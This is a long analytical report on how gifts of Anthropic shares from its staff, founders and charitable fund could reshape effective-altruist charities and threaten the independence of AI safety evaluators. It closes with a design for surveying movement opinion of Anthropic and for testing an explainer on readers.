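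| Founders' promise, in addition | 1,355 million | $100.1 billion | $128.7 billion | $164.0 billion |

Adding the founders' promise therefore nearly doubles the estimate, bringing the total to about $362 billion at the latest price. Some shares could appear in the table twice if founders also use the employee match, but removing all 242 million shares promised by staff would lower the total by only $29 billion.

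Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good". The shares in the table come to about 17% of 18 billion. Promises made after 30 September may explain some of the difference.

These sums are not equally certain. The fund already has its shares. The company has set shares aside for the match, but will hand them over only if staff keep their own promises. The founders' part is the least certain, since it depends on seven people's intentions. Anthropic still controls the most secure money, so it would be misleading to say that the company has given it away.

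### Why charities will have to wait

Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to KSL. Companies usually impose such a lock-up to stop insiders from selling large numbers of shares just after a listing. The lock-up doesn't cover every share, and Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, sold 830,000 for $75 million on 27 November, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*. The company had already let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026.

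Charities may still have to wait for the money after employees give their shares away. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money a donor has already given to charity while the donor recommends where it should go. The donor gets the tax deduction on paying in and can't take the money back, but usually faces no deadline for passing it on. An employee could honour a promise in full in 2027, and the charities she chooses might receive nothing until 2035. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, expects AI workers to give more quickly than earlier donors because they can already see what the technology does. He isn't a neutral forecaster, since his firm would gain from their business.

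Charities have started to prepare for more funding. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent months working out what would stop it from growing fast. Recipients without a phone can get one for about $15, and GiveDirectly has raised money to build a supply chain for many more phones. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work".

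Jeff Kaufman, who leads a project to detect new pandemics early, drew a similar conclusion for ordinary donors. He reasoned that if a great deal of money will reach his favourite charities next year, a dollar given this year is worth more. This is sensible if the money arrives, but if it doesn't, organisations that spent their reserves early will have less to fall back on.

### How much could reach effective altruist causes

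Not all of Anthropic's charitable money is going to effective altruism, though outsiders sometimes talk as if it were. The fund alone makes up half of TechCrunch's estimate, and Anthropic has described it mainly in terms of workers and the wider public. Founders have given to causes that few effective altruists would choose. KSL reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that at least one founder will donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children. Anthropic has also given $50 million to the city of San Francisco from outside the fund.

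Staff and founders can otherwise give as they like, and their choices will depend a good deal on whom they ask for advice. Many of the obvious advisers come from the movement. Coefficient Giving runs separate funds for global health, AI safety and animal welfare, and it invites donors who plan to give more than $250,000 a year to join them. It has already raised over $300 million for global health and wellbeing from people other than its main funders. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar help to people who want to fund AI safety. GiveWell is a natural choice for donors who want to save lives but don't want to research charities themselves.

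TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions also suggested that much of the money would go to organisations linked to effective altruism and AI safety. Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger said in a public discussion in July that his organisation might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to "play an overwhelmingly dominant role".

Even a small part of the total would transform the movement. In early December, the staff's promises, the match and the founders' promise together came to about $260 billion. If a quarter of that went to causes the movement favours, they would receive $65 billion, and if only 5% did, $13 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to KSL, about twice the total it published a year earlier. The 25% and 5% shares are invented, because nobody has surveyed these donors, but they show why Émile Torres's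 prediction of billions for the movement is plausible even if most of the money goes elsewhere.

The risk to independence also depends on which causes receive the money. Peter Singer sees the new wealth as a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty. Cameron Meyer Shorb, whose Wild Animal Initiative funds research on the welfare of wild animals, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. He has met a couple of Anthropic employees but thinks relationships with their philanthropic advisers may matter more. A charity that hands out bed nets or studies wild birds can take Anthropic shares without much danger to its work, since nobody relies on it to judge AI companies, but the same gift to a group that tests Anthropic's models is more troubling.

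### Would safety groups go easy on their donors?

A 2026 post on the movement's online forum set out the worry. Effective altruists ranked AI safety among the top causes, which led some of them to take jobs at AI companies. These employees became rich as the companies grew in value, and they will now fund the organisations that evaluate AI companies, often through channels the movement built. The author compared the result to regulatory capture, although nobody had planned it. The post borrowed the name "Moloch" from the writer Scott Alexander, who uses it for situations in which reasonable individual choices add up to something nobody wants.

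On this account, no donor has to threaten anyone. Anthropic employees will give to groups whose work they respect, and they will tend to respect research that helps a frontier company operate more safely. A group that concludes the company should stop will attract less of their money. After ten years it may have closed, while a group doing the research they favour will have grown, even if every researcher at both was honest throughout.

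The author thought AI safety was especially exposed because it gives donors so little feedback. A malaria charity can count nets and deaths, but a group that tries to prevent a catastrophe has to rely on experts to judge its work, and many of those experts work for AI companies or have friends who do. A mistaken view could therefore last a long time.

The author argued that a group loses its independence when it can no longer afford to publish a finding that hurts its funders, even if it has no such finding now. An institute that lives on a drug company's money has this problem even if the drug works. This answers the possible objection that effective altruists are just paying for what they believe in, as environmentalists pay for environmental research. The argument seems right, and it means that evidence of Anthropic's good conduct doesn't settle whether effective altruist organisations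 are independent.

A better reply is that Anthropic has many donors, and their views differ. Thousands of employees take part in the match, and some staff, such as Evan Hubinger, have openly doubted that the company is on track. The author accepted that staff differ and claimed only that they would agree enough to shift funding overall, because they share colleagues, information and an interest in the company's success. A commenter added that hiring already narrows the range of views, since the people who most oppose Anthropic don't apply.

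The post also predicted what should happen over the next five years if the worry is justified. Gifts from Anthropic shares should supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits. Groups that recommend binding limits on AI development should grow more slowly than the rest of the field. METR should grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic unless it finds substantial funding from governments or others outside the industry. The author would admit to being wrong if more than half of the field's money came from outside the industry and the field's findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

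The 40% threshold looks easy to reach. If staff and the company's match gave just 5% of their shares to AI safety over ten years, that would be about $480 million a year at the latest price, compared with the roughly $600 million that Tuna and Moskovitz gave to all their causes in fiscal 2025. But a large share of funding shows only that the field depends on these donors, not that they have changed its conclusions. Groups that want binding limits might also grow slowly because they are badly run or because voters dislike their proposals. A better test would compare reviewers who rely on Anthropic's donors with reviewers who don't, such as government institutes, when both test the same model. If the first group were consistently milder about Anthropic but not about OpenAI, it would be hard to explain the difference by anything other than the funding.

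### Karnofsky's warning and Elmore's accusation

Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and says these bodies must have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky pointed out that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews, as Transformer reports.

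His saying so publicly counts in his favour, since a company planning to influence its reviewers secretly would be unlikely to announce how. A payment from Anthropic, which the company could stop after a bad report, also differs from gifts from hundreds of employees who may never read the report. But the rule about financial interests becomes hard to apply. A reviewer that still holds donated shares clearly has a financial interest in the company. One that sold its shares last year and hopes for more next year formally has no such interest, but it has a reason to avoid annoying the donors.

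A falling share price could have the same effect. Anthropic's shares lost 36% between their high on the first day and their low six days later. A reviewer that received 40% of its income in these shares and held them throughout would have lost about a seventh of its income. It might reasonably worry that a damning report would cause a similar fall.

Holly Elmore thinks the bias already exists, and has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her campaign group, PauseAI US, "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving's ties to Anthropic give her claim some support. Its main funders invested in the company early, although they have since moved their stake to a nonprofit, and Coefficient Giving now hopes to attract Anthropic's staff as donors. Transformer expects little of the new money to reach PauseAI or other groups that want AI development to stop.

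The accusation is about motive, however, and a refusal to fund a group is weak evidence of the funder's reasons. Grantmakers with no stake in AI companies could also decide that a campaign for a halt won't succeed, or that it would make milder laws harder to pass. Elmore also has an interest, because her organisation would benefit if the charge embarrassed Coefficient Giving into funding it. Transformer was willing to publish the accusation even though it is funded largely by Coefficient Giving. To support the charge, Elmore would need to show that Coefficient Giving rejects groups hostile to Anthropic while funding similar campaigns against other companies.

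### Where the comparison with FTX fails

Effective altruist charities have already had one rich donor whose money disappeared. In 2022 the Future Fund, which gave away Sam Bankman-Fried's money, promised grants to many of them, and some made plans that relied on the money. When FTX collapsed that November, charities lost grants they were expecting and faced demands to return money they had already received, because it might have belonged to FTX's customers.

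The second danger hardly applies to Anthropic. The company sells a real product, and its staff earned their shares legally. Kaufman told Transformer that even if the AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations that employees had already made. A charity that sells its shares and puts the cash in a bank would keep that money if the shares later crashed.

Money that has only been promised could vanish in either case. Anthropic's donors are far more numerous than FTX's, which protects charities if one of them loses interest, but nearly all their fortunes depend on the same share price, so a fall in Anthropic's shares would make thousands of donors poorer at once. Shorb says that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, but relying on three thousand employees of one company carries a similar risk.

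Anthropic's money is in one respect a greater threat to its recipients' independence than FTX's was, because some of the groups that expect it exist to tell the public whether companies like Anthropic are safe. Effective altruist charities didn't audit cryptocurrency exchanges, so a grant from Bankman-Fried seldom gave them a reason to soften their published work. The FTX grants did lasting harm because the money was stolen, but Anthropic's money could lead recipients to soften their work even if it was honestly earned.

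### Keeping the reviewers independent

The forum post raised the questions of whether the movement's funders have adequate rules on conflicts of interest and whether they require the groups they support to find other donors. Disclosure is the easiest first step. A group that reviews Anthropic could publish each year the share of its income that came from the company's current and former staff, including gifts made through a donor-advised fund or a larger grantmaker. Leaving out these indirect gifts would make the figure nearly useless, because so much of the money will pass through intermediaries. Disclosure lets readers discount a favourable report, but it doesn't help a researcher who is worried about her salary.

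A grantmaker could go further and bar anyone who owns Anthropic shares, or lives with someone who does, from decisions about groups that evaluate the company. This would exclude many of the best-informed people in a small field, and it can't apply to employees who give directly. Those employees could pay into a common fund and let managers who own no shares choose which evaluators to fund. No single donor could then punish a group for a harsh report, but the managers would become very powerful. Elmore's complaint suggests that people would have little trust in them if they all held the same view on whether AI development should continue.

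More varied funding would help most but is the hardest remedy to arrange. Governments have begun to fund AI safety research through their own institutes, and foundations outside the movement, such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan, have entered the field. These funders would have to increase their spending quickly to keep pace with gifts from Anthropic's staff. Otherwise, a reviewer that wanted no more than, say, a fifth of its budget to come from those gifts would have to turn money away, which most charities find hard.

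Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient Giving, urged organisations in February 2026 to invest early in "high-integrity conduct" because reporters would give them more attention once the money came. The organisations have until the lock-up ends in the spring to write their rules. Reviewers could decide now to sell donated shares on the day they receive them. They could also decide to ask large donors for several years of funding in advance, so that they can keep operating after publishing a report those donors hate.

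## How a survey or an explainer could clear up the confusion

Better rules on donations would help safety groups stay independent, but senators and journalists would still not know what effective altruists think of Anthropic. No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of the movement about the company, so critics and defenders both rely on whichever members they happen to have read. A survey could estimate how many members hold each view. Many other mistakes about Anthropic concern facts that are already public, and a short explainer would do more than a survey to correct those.

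### What researchers have asked so far

Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises 2024 EA Survey results on causes and how to divide the movement's resources. Those answers don't show what respondents think of Anthropic, because the company's strongest supporters and its fiercest opponents would both rate AI risk as a top priority.

In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works closely with effective altruism's institutions, surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for those institutions' leaders. They strongly agreed that AI safety work should include many more people from outside the movement, and leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than the movement's other ideas. A leader could hold both opinions whether they thought well or badly of Anthropic. The organisers had also chosen attendees with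 a particular focus on branding and funding, and Rethink Priorities warned readers not to give the answers too much weight.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through posts on two forums. None of its seven main findings is about Anthropic, although at least one of the company's researchers took part. The method is more useful here than the findings. AE Studio asked people what they thought and what they believed the community thought, then compared the two.

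A February 2026 poll of 59 people at a private meeting on threats to human survival shows how much a survey's results depend on who is invited. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* gives their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 as 25%. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared a set of ideas and then reported that leaders agreed. Another listed several camps with different views, including one around Anthropic that he thought was more favourable to racing. If he is right, the organisers of such a meeting could change the attendees' overall view of Anthropic by inviting a few more people from one camp.

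Rethink Priorities has polled the general public on a much larger scale. Between July and September 2024, it asked 4,890 American adults for its Pulse project whether they had heard of effective altruism and what they thought of it. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. But the polling ended a year before David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, and two years before the Defense Department posted its slogan. Asking the same questions again now would show whether the quarrel has made effective altruism better known or less liked.

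Anthropic (2026) ran its own, bigger poll of nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 64% feared people would lose their jobs to AI. The poll is useful background on what people want from AI companies, but it doesn't show whether they connect Anthropic with effective altruism.

### Why forum votes can't fill the gap

The movement's online forum, the EA Forum, has let users add polls to their posts since April 2025, but none of the polls listed on its *Polls* page has Anthropic in its title. The forum has also held debate weeks. The earlier ones listed in *Propose a debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026) were on other subjects, such as AI welfare and whether an extra $100 million should go to animals or global health.

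The closest thing to such a survey is a pair of polls of forum readers in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025). In one, 27 people voted on which personal choices were acceptable. Between 67% and 74% accepted working at an AI company in some role, and about half of those accepted work on making models more capable. The options distinguished "safer" from "less safe" companies without naming any, so voters who disagreed about whether Anthropic was safe could have chosen the same answer. Even in a random sample of 27, a result of 70% would have a margin of error of about 17 points. Denkenberger warned that the voters were a tiny subset of the movement and might be unrepresentative.

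*Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss*, a poll on the rationalist forum LessWrong, let readers agree or disagree that Anthropic's "counterfactual impact in the world has been net positive in expectation", meaning that the world is probably better off than if the company had never existed. The organisers wanted to find subjects for debate rather than measure opinion, and many LessWrong readers are not effective altruists. People also voted publicly under their usernames, so anyone who worked at Anthropic or hoped for a grant from its staff had a reason to hesitate before voting against the company.

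The wording of one statement changed while people were voting on it. The statement concerned whether Anthropic's staff had told people that the company was committed not to "meaningfully advance" the frontier. The writer had left out "meaningfully" and restored it after a reader objected. A voter then switched from no to yes. A later count of the votes would have combined answers to two different questions.

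Comments are a worse guide than votes because people with mild opinions seldom write them and a few determined users can fill a long thread. The EA Forum also gives more voting power to users with more "karma" (points awarded by other users), so the top comment is not necessarily the one most readers agree with.

Forum polls could still be useful alongside a proper survey. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, CaML put the same questions to forum readers and a panel of 15 alignment researchers to compare their answers. If the survey's researchers posted their Anthropic questions on the forum after closing the main survey, they would learn how much forum opinion differs from the wider movement's, and readers could better interpret later forum votes.

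### Whom to survey

A survey of effective altruists should cover adults who say they identify with the movement. Researchers should ask this directly and not infer it from a pledge or a grant. They should also ask whether people used to identify with it. Former members don't belong in the main result, but if many left because of Anthropic, the remaining members will look more favourable to the company than the movement was a few years ago.

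Polling the general public won't find enough effective altruists. So few people sign the 10% Pledge that even if Americans were ten times as likely to sign as people worldwide, a sample as large as Anthropic's would be expected to contain fewer than one signatory. Researchers therefore have to start from the movement's own lists, including newsletter subscribers, local groups, conference attendees, pledge signatories and people who have used 80,000 Hours' career advice.

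Researchers should draw names at random from each list and send each person a single-use link. An open link on a forum attracts people with strong views, and supporters or opponents of Anthropic could share it with their friends. With personal links, researchers can also count how many people ignored the invitation. Because the lists overlap, they would need to remove duplicates or adjust for the higher chance of picking someone who is on several lists.

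AE Studio offered to donate $40 for each eligible respondent, which probably helped recruitment. But a donation may appeal most to people whose own organisation needs money. Paying respondents a flat fee would avoid that problem, although well-paid engineers might ignore the offer.

A survey should ask respondents how involved they are in the movement, where they work, and whether they have a stake in Anthropic. The question about a stake needs to be specific, because Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, after which anyone with a fund that follows the index will own a small part of the company. It would be better to ask whether respondents or people they live with hold Anthropic shares directly, have worked or applied to work there, or depend on donations from its staff. Some of these answers could identify a person, so researchers should promise not to publish results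 for any group smaller than about ten.

### Separate questions for separate opinions

A survey that asked only whether people approve of Anthropic would mix up several opinions. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant thought the company had done a lot of harm by driving an arms race, but that releasing Claude 3 had not contributed much to that race. He could not have expressed both views in one answer.

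The survey should first ask, "Compared with a world in which nobody had founded Anthropic, is a catastrophe from AI now less likely, more likely or about as likely?" Respondents need a "don't know" option, because many less involved members may never have thought about the question, and forcing them to choose would record opinions they don't have.

The survey should then ask whether respondents would advise a friend with the right skills to accept an offer from Anthropic to do safety research, and whether their advice would change if the job were to make the next model more capable. It should ask what they would advise rather than whether taking the job is "OK", because, as one voter in Denkenberger's poll pointed out, "OK to" asks what is ethically allowed, which may not be what is best. The questions should also describe the work instead of relying on the labels "safety" and "capabilities",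 because most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey did not regard the two as mutually exclusive.

A random half of respondents could get the same job questions about Google DeepMind. If 60% recommended the safety job at Anthropic and 58% recommended the one at Google DeepMind, the first figure would mostly reflect members' opinion of safety jobs rather than of Anthropic.

A survey should ask about trust by naming a specific commitment and a date. For example, it could ask how likely it is that independent evaluators inside Anthropic will still be free to publish their findings at the end of 2027. Respondents can give a percentage, and in 2028 anyone can check who was too trusting and who was too suspicious. If the survey just asked whether respondents trust Anthropic, some would answer about its honesty and others about its competence.

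"Does Anthropic represent the movement?" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the company belongs to the movement, or that its executives speak for effective altruists. The survey should ask about each separately, since critics claim the first and the company's leaders deny both. A member of the movement could regard Anthropic as a product of effective altruism but strongly object to Dario Amodei being the movement's spokesman.

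Each survey question should contain only one proposal. AE Studio reported that roughly two-thirds of alignment researchers seemed to support "pausing or slowing" AI development. Holly Elmore wants a halt and Amodei wants a slower pace, so both could have agreed.

### How weighting changes the answer

Even a well-run survey will probably overrepresent committed members, because they are more likely to open the email. The example below uses invented numbers to show how much this can skew the results.

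Suppose 400 effective altruists answer the question about danger, where "approve" means they think Anthropic makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose also that highly engaged members are 70% of the respondents but only 30% of the movement.

| Group | Respondents | Share of respondents | Share of movement | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged | 280 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Less engaged | 120 | 30% | 70% | 40% |

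Counting every answer equally, 244 of the 400 approve, or 61%. A newspaper would report that most effective altruists think Anthropic reduces the danger. Weighting corrects the imbalance by counting each group according to its share of the movement:

weighted result = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂

Suppose highly engaged people make up 70% of a survey's respondents but 30% of the movement, and that 70% of them approve, compared with 40% of less engaged people. Weighting each group by its share of the movement gives an overall approval rate of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49, or 49%. Each highly engaged respondent then counts as 0.43 of a person and each less engaged one as 2.33.

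The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the result and n the number of answers. For 49% and 400 answers it is 4.9 percentage points. That is slightly too optimistic here, because the weighted result relies heavily on only 120 less engaged people. The formula that allows for this is

1.96 × √(W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With n₁ = 280 and n₂ = 120, the margin of error is 6.3 points. True approval could plausibly be between about 43% and 55%, so it would be accurate to report that the movement is roughly evenly divided.

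A larger sample with the same proportions would not have corrected the unweighted figure. With 4,000 respondents, it would still be 61%, but the margin of error would shrink to 1.5 points, making the wrong figure look more precise.

Anthropic's own employees would change the result only slightly in this example, though critics might suspect them of swinging it. If 20 of the 400 respondents worked there and 18 of them approved, leaving them out would lower the unweighted figure from 61% to 59%. The imbalance in engagement has a far larger effect.

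### What weighting cannot repair

The weights depend on the makeup of the movement, which nobody knows. Anthropic could adjust its poll of Americans to match the US Census, but there is no census of effective altruists. The EA Survey also tends to attract committed people, so using it as the benchmark would copy its bias. In the example, every ten points added to the highly engaged share raises weighted approval by three points. If that share were 50% instead of 30%, approval would be 55%. Researchers should publish the result for several plausible shares, so readers can see how much it depends on the assumption.

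Weighting also assumes that the people who answered resemble the people in the same group who didn't. Less engaged members who choose to answer questions about Anthropic may be unusually angry with it. If approval among all less engaged members were 55% rather than 40%, true approval in the movement would be about 60%, and reweighting the 400 answers could not reveal the error. Researchers could phone a small random sample of people who ignored the invitation and ask them only the question about danger. If their answers differed a lot from those of the original respondents, readers would know not to rely on the main result.

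Some people won't answer honestly, however the survey is designed. Someone applying for a job at Anthropic, for example, may doubt that their answers are anonymous. It would help to have the data kept by an organisation that isn't hoping for donations from the company's staff.

### Measuring what outsiders get wrong

To find out whether outsiders are mistaken about what effective altruists think, researchers need to survey both groups. They would ask members for their own views and ask people outside the movement to guess the members' answers, with questions such as, "Out of 100 effective altruists, how many do you think would say that Anthropic makes a catastrophe less likely?"

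The gap between outsiders' average guess and the members' weighted answer measures the misperception. Suppose 1,000 outsiders guess 75% on average, again an invented figure. If members' true approval is about 49%, outsiders overestimate it by about 26 points. The margin of error on that gap would be roughly six or seven points, mostly because of uncertainty in the members' figure.

An average can hide large mistakes that cancel out. If half the outsiders guessed 20 and the other half guessed 78, the average would match the true figure of 49, although everybody was wrong by 29 points. This could easily happen in a political quarrel, with one side believing that the movement adores Anthropic and the other that it despises the company. Researchers should therefore also report how far the typical guess is from the truth in either direction.

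Outsiders who have never heard of effective altruism can't have a misperception about its members, but they will probably guess 50, which in the example would make them look almost perfectly informed. The survey should first ask people whether they know the term and then have them describe it in their own words, since some people claim to recognise anything. A separate sample of journalists and congressional staff would be worth the extra cost, because knowledgeable outsiders may be scarce and mistakes by these two groups do the most damage.

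The survey should also ask effective altruists to guess what other members think of Anthropic. AE Studio found that members misjudged one another's views. They predicted that others would rate the promise of work on AI risk at an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale, but the actual average was 3.84. They also expected more than 40% to agree that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and only about a quarter did. The respondents were forum volunteers, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole movement. But if members misjudge one another's views on Anthropic by 20 points, the press has hardly misled an outsider who is wrong by 25. Members and outsiders may both have been listening to the same few prominent people.

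Researchers could also ask outsiders to guess some facts, such as what proportion of Anthropic's staff have signed the 10% Pledge. This part could start straight away, because researchers can check the guesses against public records without surveying any effective altruists.

### What an explainer should contain

An explainer should be short enough for a reporter to use on deadline. It should treat ideas, people, money and control separately. Every claim needs a date and a source next to it. The table shows how a writer could turn four common claims into ones that readers can check.

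| Tie | Loose claim | Dated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Anthropic's leaders believe in effective altruism | The company's president wrote in 2017 that she was excited about effective altruism. In March 2025 she told Wired that she didn't identify with the terminology. |
| People | Anthropic is full of effective altruists | By late 2026, newspapers had counted 50 to 60 current and former employees who had signed the 10% Pledge. The company had about 5,300 staff. |
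| Money | Effective altruists fund Anthropic | People with ties to the movement supplied at least 71% of the $704 million raised by April 2022. Their known investments make up at most 0.5% of everything raised before the listing. |
| Control | The movement runs the board | Of the four people due to be trustees at the end of 2026, one has a known career tie to the movement. The founders hold 50.1% of most shareholder votes. |

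Where possible, the writer should cite original documents, such as the prospectus, the public list of signatories or Open Philanthropy's disclosure about its 2017 grant. The writer should also say when a claim rests on unnamed people. Dates matter most for claims about control, since three trustees joined or left between July and October 2026. An undated sentence about the trustees copied from a 2024 article would now be badly wrong. The writer should set a date for the next update and keep old versions online with a list of corrections.

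For each claim, the explainer should also warn readers against the mistake they are most likely to make, such as treating the number of signatories as the number of effective altruists.

Almost anyone who knows enough to write the explainer will have a personal stake in the subject. The writer should disclose any Anthropic shares, any past or hoped-for job at an AI company, who pays their salary, and whether a partner or close friend works at Anthropic. They should also say whether they used Claude. Claude wrote most of the report on the February 2026 poll, and the publishers disclosed this and said they had checked every claim. Readers have even more reason to want this disclosure in an article about Claude's maker.

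An explainer's credibility would depend partly on who published it, even if the publisher disclosed its ties. Anthropic knows the most about its own staff, but few critics would believe an explainer it published. The Centre for Effective Altruism would have the same problem. A university or news organisation without money from AI companies or the movement's funders would be more credible, especially if it asked both Émile Torres and an Anthropic employee to look for mistakes before publication. If they still disagreed about a sentence, the publisher could print the objection below it.

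### Testing it on readers

The people most likely to praise an explainer are those who already understood the subject, so praise doesn't show whether it works. Researchers could test the explainer on 1,000 people who have heard of Anthropic. A random half would read it, and the other half would read an article of the same length about something else. Everyone would answer the same questions before and after reading. The second group is needed because people sometimes change their answers just from thinking about a question twice.

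Suppose, using invented numbers, that both groups first guess that 30% of Anthropic's staff have signed the pledge. Afterwards, the average guess is 4% among those who read the explainer and 27% among the others. Guesses fell by 26 points among readers and 3 among the others, so the explainer lowered them by 23 points. A real test would use the same subtraction. For true-or-false questions, groups of 500 give a margin of error of about six points on the difference between them, which is small enough to detect any worthwhile improvement.

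The test must include true statements about the ties as well as false ones. If readers learn that only about 1% of the staff have signed, some may conclude that the whole connection is a myth. Researchers should ask readers, before and after they read the explainer, whether people with ties to the movement supplied most of Anthropic's early money. If fewer people get this right afterward, the explainer has led some of them to underestimate the ties.

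Researchers should question everyone again a month later, since many readers will remember the argument and forget the numbers. A version of the explainer cut to about 60 words is also worth testing, because far more people will read a summary in a news story than the explainer itself. Researchers should report results separately for Republicans and Democrats, because a text that informs only people who already like Anthropic won't do much to calm a political quarrel.

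Success shouldn't depend on whether readers think better of Anthropic or effective altruism afterwards, because someone could answer every question correctly and still object to both.

### Questions that opinion cannot settle

A survey could find that 90% of effective altruists think Anthropic makes AI safer, and they could all be wrong. Even specialists disagree about the danger Anthropic is supposed to reduce. In the February 2026 poll, individual estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment ranged from 5% to 95%. Averaging such people's opinions about Anthropic's effect on that chance wouldn't measure the effect itself.

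An explainer is similarly limited. It can set out who elects the directors, but not what a trustee told Dario Amodei in private or why his sister dropped the effective altruist label.

Disapproval among effective altruists wouldn't end the movement's ties to Anthropic either. Even if 80% of them told researchers that the company should never have existed, its employees could still give billions of dollars to the movement's charities.
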